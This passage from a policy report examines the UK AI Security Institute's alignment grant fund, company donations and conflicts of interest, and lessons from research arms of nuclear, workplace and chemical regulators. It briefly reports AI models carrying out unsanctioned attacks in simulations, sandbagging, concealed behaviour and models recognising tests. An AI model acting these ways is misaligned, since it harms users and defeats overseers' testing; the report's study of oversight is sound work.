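That is about two and a half years of one person's work. At £250,000 a year it would cost £640,000, or 2.4 percent of the fund, which seems a reasonable price for choosing well. If each of the 740 unsuccessful teams spent three days on its application, together they spent another ten years of work.

The timetable may have been a bigger problem than the cost. It allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist, which meant reviewing more than 100 applications a day. If the institute kept to it, reviewers probably read some unusual ideas very quickly.

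Once a project starts, DSIT's model agreement gives the government tight control over the money. Officials review the grant every month and pay only after the team has spent the money, and either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. A £450,000 project that lasts 18 months spends £25,000 a month, so its host could be owed more than £50,000 before the first payment arrives. A large university can cover that, but a small nonprofit might not be able to, and the fund pays in advance only in exceptional cases.

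A government has less control over research it funds outside the institute than over research by the institute's own staff. Ministers can ask staff to investigate a recent incident, and Parliament can ask ministers about the results. Ministers can stop a grantee's project, but they can't tell the grantee to work on something else.

The fund also recommends rather short projects. The Alignment Project's *Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that the institute pays for directly, compared with six to 24 months for the fund as a whole. Projects this short are an odd use of public money if one reason for spending it is that governments can be more patient than companies.

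Grants spread the risk of losing people. If the lead researcher on one of the 60 projects moves to another university, the agreement for that project ends, but the other 59 are unaffected.

### How grants and in-house research help each other

The institute's own researchers did much of the work of running the grants. As "research sponsors", they read the first applications and then spent three or four weeks helping shortlisted teams improve their methods and budgets. A separate panel judged the final versions, because sponsors might favour proposals they had worked on. During a project, the sponsor and the team typically talk once a month.

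An institute that funds outside researchers and also employs its own can improve the research on both sides. A university team might develop a test for concealed behaviour on an open-weight model. Unlike a grant office with no researchers, the institute could then try the test on a closed model that the team can't use. It could also warn the team that models have started to recognise a certain kind of test, months before anyone publishes the finding.

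The grants also depend on the institute's own alignment team. If the team shrinks, the payments continue, but the advice gets worse and fewer people can use the results. An institute that replaced its researchers with grants to save money would lose part of what makes the grants useful.

### Company money in a public fund

The Alignment Project lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as backers, but not Google DeepMind. The institute tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and it made its agreement with Microsoft three months after Microsoft became a backer.

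A company might use its contribution to steer grants towards research that suits it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money doesn't influence the selection. OpenAI joined after experts had vetted the proposals, and its contribution let the fund accept about 12 more of them, at the average grant size. Renaissance Philanthropy, another backer, helps administer the money. This is fairly reassuring about OpenAI's role in the first round.

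The general rules are looser and let each funder score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the start, but it isn't clear whether either company did this. Partners can also set their own contract terms, and the fund decides on publication limits case by case, depending partly on where the money comes from, so a project funded by a developer could face restrictions that a state-funded one wouldn't. Commercial applicants may receive investment in exchange for shares, which gives the investor a reason to keep valuable findings private.

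Company money might also make the institute reluctant to criticise a donor. The sums are modest, though. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 8 percent of the institute's annual budget, and it pays for grants, not for the institute's staff. Outsiders can't see what the institute leaves out of its reports, but it has published unfavourable findings about its donors' models. On 28 September 2026, seven months after it announced OpenAI's contribution, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The following month it published the study of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

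The published safeguards mostly cover applicants and reviewers. The fund considers conflicts of interest from the first stage, and DSIT's agreement requires grantees to have procedures for managing them. The published guidance doesn't address the fact that the institute tests its donors' models.

Advisers can have conflicts of interest too. Bengio is one of the experts who guide the fund's research focus, and LawZero received a grant. Nothing suggests that Bengio took part in that decision, and in a small field, good advisers will often be good applicants. The fund could remove most of the doubt by publishing who recused themselves from which decisions.

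The fund could treat the companies similarly, by having them pay into a common pool several years in advance, giving them no say over individual projects, and publishing how much each one gave. Some might then give less. If OpenAI had refused to contribute on these terms, the fund would have lost about a fifth of its projects, but the scheme would have continued.

### The chair of ARIA and Anthropic

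The September 2026 dispute over Matt Clifford was about a more personal conflict of interest. He chaired ARIA and was also to deal with governments outside North America for Anthropic. Officials had known about his plans since 31 July, according to a letter to MPs from the science minister, McDonald (2026). In August they agreed that he could keep both jobs if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic.

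The appointment became public on 2 September. Two days later, Chi Onwurah asked in her House of Commons letter how officials had assessed the conflict and what would stop valuable information from reaching Anthropic. Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September, as Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports. He said he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The same day, the Business and Trade Committee also wrote to ministers, in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), asking them to publish their assessments and say whether they would review the rules on such moves.

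The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that ARIA is also an Anthropic customer, with a commercial licence. Both organisations said that Clifford had no part in their commercial dealings, and nobody has accused him of doing anything improper.

McDonald replied that Clifford could stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also ordered a review of how the department handles conflicts. The letter lists the safeguards in detail but doesn't explain why officials had thought the first set would be enough.

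Public registers of interests help only partly. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023) lists directorships and business interests, but members disclose their personal shareholdings privately. Shareholdings are among the interests the public has most reason to know about, because a small stake in this field can become a fortune within a few years.

Stepping aside works when a conflict of interest affects a few easily identified decisions. The chair of an agency with a £59 million AI programme might have had to step aside often, since many choices about AI research could help or hurt a leading developer. The problem is harder for the UK institute, because it can't step aside from testing OpenAI's models.

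### Do large private donors make public grants unnecessary?

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is worth more than four times the whole Alignment Project. If donors will pay on that scale, the state has little reason to fund the same research on debate. But most private money comes in much smaller amounts. The Foresight Institute awards a total of $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, according to its *Request for Proposals*, enough for about eight or nine projects of the Alignment Project's average size.

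A large donor can also leave gaps by backing people and ideas it already knows. OpenAI argues that because today's main approaches to alignment may not work for future systems, the field needs independent teams whose ideas don't all depend on the same assumptions. An open competition is a good way to find such teams, though it will also attract many weak proposals.

The Challenge Fund sensibly gives priority to work that wouldn't happen without its support. For alignment, that probably means research that might embarrass a developer, undermine a major donor's favourite approach, or bring in people from fields that donors don't follow. Private donors already fund popular ideas, so public grants are needed more for research like this.

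A second round could begin with the 41 proposals that the fund shortlisted and then turned down. Funding all of them at the average grant size would cost about £18 million. Some surely deserved rejection, but the institute's researchers have already helped improve the proposals, and the applicants should know by now whether anyone else will fund them.

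## What do research arms of other regulators show?

The first alignment grants may not produce many results before 2028, but governments have employed safety scientists in other industries for half a century. Some work inside the body that makes the rules, and others work in a separate body alongside it.

| Research body | Position | Main work | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, US | Inside the nuclear regulator | Checking and extending the industry's safety analyses | Rarely |
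| National Center for Toxicological Research, US | Inside the food and drug regulator, but apart from the offices that approve products | Studying how chemicals harm the body | Mainly better tests |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), US | Beside the workplace regulator, in another department | Studying hazards and recommending limits | Yes |
| Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), France | Beside the nuclear regulator until 2025, then merged with it | Research, and expert opinions on nuclear plants | Sometimes |
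| Buxton laboratory, UK | Inside the Health and Safety Executive | Investigating accidents and testing equipment | Sometimes |

### Confirmatory research in nuclear power

Until the mid-1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The Senate Committee on Government Operations cited growing criticism of "a basic conflict" between the two jobs in its report on the bill to separate them, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). Congress gave the development of energy technology to one agency and regulation to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

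*42 USC 5845* gives the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own research office. The office recommends the research that the commission considers necessary for licensing and related work, then does it or pays someone else to. Lawmakers evidently thought the regulator could study reactors without the conflict of interest that developing them would create.

Much of the office's work is "confirmatory research", which repeats or extends an applicant's safety analysis. Suppose a company wants to run a reactor at higher power. It calculates that in an accident the metal around the fuel would reach 1,150°C, below the American limit of about 1,200°C. The research office runs its own computer model, which it has checked against experiments, and gets 1,220°C. The commission can then refuse permission until the company explains the difference.

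These temperatures are invented, but the example reflects the research office's actual purpose. *A Strong and Viable Technical Service Organization* (West, Thomas and Iyengar, 2014), an account by three of the office's staff, describes the main aim as being able to "confirm or refute" what the industry puts forward. A licensing office usually asks for the work and sets a deadline. The research office also studies problems that the industry may be neglecting, and some of this research is for decisions five or more years away.

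In AI, confirmatory research most resembles the fourth of the five kinds of work, explaining the causes of a behaviour. The UK institute did very similar work when it investigated Mythos 5 alongside Anthropic. Rerunning a developer's capability or behaviour tests would also count as confirmatory. The sandbagging exercise was closer to forward-looking research, because its researchers were preparing for a problem that testers hadn't yet found in real models. Designing a new training method is neither confirmatory nor forward-looking research.

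One of the office's projects dealt with a cooling problem in pressurised-water reactors. If a pipe breaks, pumps collect the spilled water from a pit called a sump and send it back to cool the fuel. Loose insulation can block the screens over the sump, and chemical reactions in the water can make the blockage worse. According to West and colleagues, the office first ran small studies to find out whether the chemistry was a concern. It then did joint experiments with the industry, followed by a larger programme of its own that identified further questions for the industry to study. The regulator's scientists had helped establish the problem, and American operators eventually fitted much larger screens.

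The office could have done more work on remedies. In 1977, Congress added a duty to plan projects for "new or improved safety systems", according to the amendment history in *42 U.S.C. § 5845*. Yet West and colleagues describe an office that mostly checks and anticipates. A mandate to develop remedies evidently doesn't guarantee that a regulator will make them a large part of its work.

### How the research office declined

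The office was well funded in the 1980s. The National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development* puts the NRC's research funding at about $108 million for fiscal 1986, and the research director had more than 200 professional staff. But a committee that examined the programme that year found it in poor condition.

The National Academies' *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research* mostly criticized how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) managed its research. In the early 1980s the NRC had merged its research office with the office that wrote standards, hoping to make it easier to turn results into rules. Former standards staff gradually replaced the research managers, and fewer senior people had done research themselves. The licensing office made little use of the results. The study called for junior managers from the two offices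 to meet at least weekly, because formal reports weren't getting the findings across.

The most serious gap was in research on human error. Operators' mistakes had contributed to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but seven years later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was doing almost no research on the subject. The National Research Council's *Revitalizing Nuclear Safety Research* (1986) argues that the NRC needed its own programme "just to keep track of developments". This is the smart-buyer argument applied to a regulator with far more money than any AI institute.

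Reform didn't solve the problem permanently. In 2001 the NRC published the views of 17 outside experts in *Role and Direction of Nuclear Regulatory Research*. They generally agreed that the research office's funding was dangerously low, and thought budget cuts and staff departures had weakened its expertise in some fields. They also worried about how the NRC could stay independent while relying on other people's data.

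Critics have accused the NRC of capture, or serving the industry it was supposed to regulate. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) criticizes its "pro-industry tilt" and points to high-priority safety issues that had gone unresolved for nearly 20 years. That charge is about the whole commission, whereas the evidence on its research office points more to neglect than to capture. An AI institute's alignment research could be neglected too if its testers stopped reading it.

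### Research without the power to make rules

NIOSH is more like the UK institute. Congress created it in 1970 along with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces rules for American workplaces. NIOSH belongs to the health department and OSHA to the labour department. NIOSH studies hazards, recommends exposure limits and approves respirators. It had about 1,000 staff at the end of 2024, according to Healthcare Dive.

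A research body that is separate from the regulator can't make it act, and its recommendations can take decades to have any effect. In 1974 NIOSH, a US research agency, recommended a stricter limit for silica, a dust that scars the lungs of miners and builders. OSHA, the regulator, adopted the same figure 42 years later, in 2016. Much of that delay came from legal procedure and industry opposition rather than any failure of NIOSH's science.

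NIOSH also develops remedies. It helped develop a monitor that coal miners wear to measure the dust they breathe at work. In 2014 the mine safety regulator, a third agency, made coal companies use it. This arrangement avoids most of the conflict of interest that worried critics of a British institute with its own training methods, because the monitor's inventors didn't decide whether companies had to buy it.

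NIOSH also has a legal right to enter workplaces and question employers, although it can't fine anyone. A government could give an AI institute a similar right of access without making it a regulator.

### Toxic chemicals and a model escalator

The National Center for Toxicological Research in Arkansas is part of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but it doesn't approve products. The Nixon administration set it up in 1971 on a former biological-weapons site to study the effects of chemicals and improve the methods for testing them. It has a few hundred staff. In 1985 its scientists reported that gentian violet, a dye that farmers used to keep mould out of poultry feed, caused tumours in mice. Six years later the FDA ruled that nobody had shown the dye to be safe in animal feed.

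The centre's work on BPA, a chemical in food packaging, went less well. In a 2014 study its scientists found no harm in rats at low doses, but the control rats had accidentally taken in some BPA too. Critics argued that the study therefore couldn't show that low doses were safe. A government laboratory can make a mistake that favours an industry even if the industry hasn't captured the laboratory, so independent checks are as necessary for its results as for a company's.

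Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has its laboratory in Buxton, Derbyshire, with several hundred scientists and other specialists. The Health and Safety at Work Act requires HSE to "make such arrangements as it considers appropriate" for research, according to HSE's *Statement of compliance with the Concordat to Support Research Integrity for 2025-2026*. HSE can therefore largely decide how much research to do and on what subjects.

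One of the laboratory's best-known experiments followed the King's Cross fire of 1987, which killed 31 people in a London Underground station. Scientists at Harwell had used a computer simulation to work out how a small fire on an escalator spread so fast. The simulation showed the flames lying flat along the escalator's sloping trench instead of rising, which many experts found hard to believe. HSE built a one-third-scale escalator at Buxton and set fire to it, and the flames lay flat as predicted. New fire regulations for underground stations followed in 1989.

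The Buxton experiment recreated an accident to find its cause, as the replays of the Mythos 5 incident did. But an AI model may behave differently if it recognises the replica, whereas a replica escalator burns like a real one. The laboratory also sells testing and research to companies, some of which HSE inspects. This is an obvious conflict of interest, even if it has never changed a result. Developers' money creates a similar conflict in the Alignment Project.

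### France puts research and regulation together

Until 2025, France kept its nuclear research institute, IRSN, separate from ASN, the authority that made regulatory decisions. The Assemblée nationale records that IRSN had 1,770 staff and spent 40 percent of its budget on research, which supported its safety advice. The separation was never complete, because about three-quarters of IRSN's spending on technical support to public bodies went to supporting ASN.

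IRSN proposed safety measures as well as checking the operators' analyses. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, it proposed that every French nuclear plant have a "hardened core" of equipment, such as generators and emergency water supplies, able to survive an extreme earthquake or flood. As with the miners' dust monitor, a separate body, in this case ASN, required the operators to install it.

A law of May 2024 merged ASN and IRSN into a single authority, ASNR, from 1 January 2025. The government wanted an organisation suited to a period of new reactor construction. The CGT's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN*, a trade union paper against the merger, argues that whoever makes a decision should not control the risk assessment behind it. An expert who works for the decision-maker may feel pressure to produce a convenient answer, and the public may never learn that the two disagreed.

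The merger is too recent to show whether that has happened, but its drawbacks are clearer. The plan was to combine 1,600 IRSN employees with 500 civil servants from ASN, according to the Assemblée nationale. The combined body had a 2025 budget of €380 million, 325 inspectors and about 100 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers (ASNR, 2025). ASNR describes itself as fully operational in a report dated March 2026. But in an opinion on its budget, ASNR (2026) warns of a cut of about €30 million from annual running costs of €135 million, with staff numbers falling from 2027 while the merger is still creating extra work.

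A British government that wanted to combine the UK institute with a new AI regulator should expect the merger to take a similar amount of time and attention. It would also have to decide whether the researchers could publish an opinion the regulator had rejected.

### The American cuts of 2025

In April 2025 the US health department sent layoff notices to about 90 percent of NIOSH's staff. On 14 May a federal judge ordered the department to restore the staff and health checks that mining law requires. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said 328 people were back, according to ASSP's *NIOSH Reinstatements a Critical Step Forward for Worker Safety*. AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, recounts that later that month the department proposed cutting the institute's funding by 80 percent.

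In January 2026 the department revoked the remaining layoff notices. UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!* reports that about 873 positions were restored and that Congress then gave NIOSH $366.8 million for fiscal 2026. The institute survived, but Safety+Health's *Federal government revokes layoff notices for NIOSH staff* notes that many employees had presumably found other jobs during the months away.

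The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) closed its research office, a move it announced in July 2025. The office had 1,540 positions and ten facilities, and its designers had meant to insulate it from politics, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *EPA’s research and development office eliminated; thousands laid off*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Proposed Reorganization of Its Office of Research and Development* (2025), EPA planned to move scientists into its offices for subjects such as air and water, and to create a smaller science office that would put research "at the forefront" of rulemaking.

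The new office opened that October. *EPA finalizes reorganization of research office* (Willson, Bogardus and Borst, 2025) reports that some staff feared political interference in their research and that Senate appropriators had tried to block the change. According to E&E News' *EPA to formally shutter research branch* (2026), EPA told Congress in February 2026 that the old office was ending. The agency planned to reassign the remaining employees in March, without further layoffs or site closures. The future of EPA's programme for assessing chemical hazards was unclear, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026).

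The NRC's research office fared better when the commission reorganised in 2026. The commission dissolved its separate security office and folded its enforcement office into other parts of the agency. The research office stayed because it is written into the 1974 act and only Congress can abolish it, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026). It also took over the commission's technical training.

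The NRC's research programme may still shrink. The commission's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2026) sets out plans for a "right-sized" programme that relies more on work by other federal agencies. The commission's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut reactor safety spending by 8.3 percent, partly by reducing reactor research, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less*.

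Being inside a regulator or beside one didn't protect researchers, since both groups lost jobs in 2025. The law that created the NRC's research office helped protect it, but NIOSH was also created by law and still had layoffs. The first NIOSH staff were brought back because the law specifically required monitoring of miners' health, and a judge could enforce that duty. An AI institute might be better protected by a duty to investigate every serious incident and publish the results within six months than by a general mission to advance AI safety.

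### How far does the comparison hold?

The industries these regulators oversee have better-established science than AI does. The limit on reactor fuel temperature exists because engineers spent decades heating the metal and recording when it failed. Nobody can name an equivalent limit for how willing a model may be to deceive its users, or measure that willingness reliably if the model recognises the test. An AI institute therefore has much less to confirm, and often has to work out what a good safety analysis would contain before it can check one.

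That difference may strengthen the case for publicly funded research. The National Research Council thought the nuclear industry should pay for much of the research that regulators needed, but that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should pay when its independence was at stake, when it needed results quickly, or when too little was known for anyone to specify what the industry should study. Alignment fits the third case well. That doesn't mean an institute's own staff should do the work, since the NRC has always bought much of its research from government laboratories and contractors.

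Legal power is the most important difference for confirmatory research. An applicant for a reactor licence must supply a safety analysis, and the NRC can order a company to do more research. The National Research Council wanted the NRC to use that power more often, provided its staff could visit the facilities, see the raw data and interpret it themselves. The EU AI Office can make similar demands. The UK institute can't, and it could check Anthropic's account of the July incident largely because the incident happened in the institute's own tests.

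AI models also change much faster than nuclear reactors. American reactors are licensed for 40 years, and the licences can be extended, so a five-year study is still useful when it ends. A five-year study of one AI model's behaviour would end long after the developer had withdrawn the model. An institute would do better to study problems that recur across generations of models, such as sandbagging, and to limit its investigations of particular models to a few months.

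All five bodies have also worked for or alongside a regulator that could turn their findings into rules, though it sometimes ignored them. Most AI institutes have no such partner. The UK institute can recommend a remedy, but without a regulator to act on it, the recommendation might never become a rule, even after a wait as long as the 42 years for silica.

These five cases show that a public body can study hazards for decades without designing the products it studies. They can't prove that government research made the industries safer, because we can't observe how the same industries would have fared without it. When NIOSH and IRSN developed remedies, another body decided whether companies had to adopt them. An AI institute could copy that arrangement if its country had a separate regulator.

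The decline of the NRC's research office is the more useful warning for an institute that already has alignment researchers. The office kept its legal mandate and a large budget, but its managers lost touch with research and colleagues elsewhere in the agency stopped using its results. Even without settled science or legal powers, an institute could guard against this by promoting people who still run experiments and having its testers help choose what the alignment researchers study.
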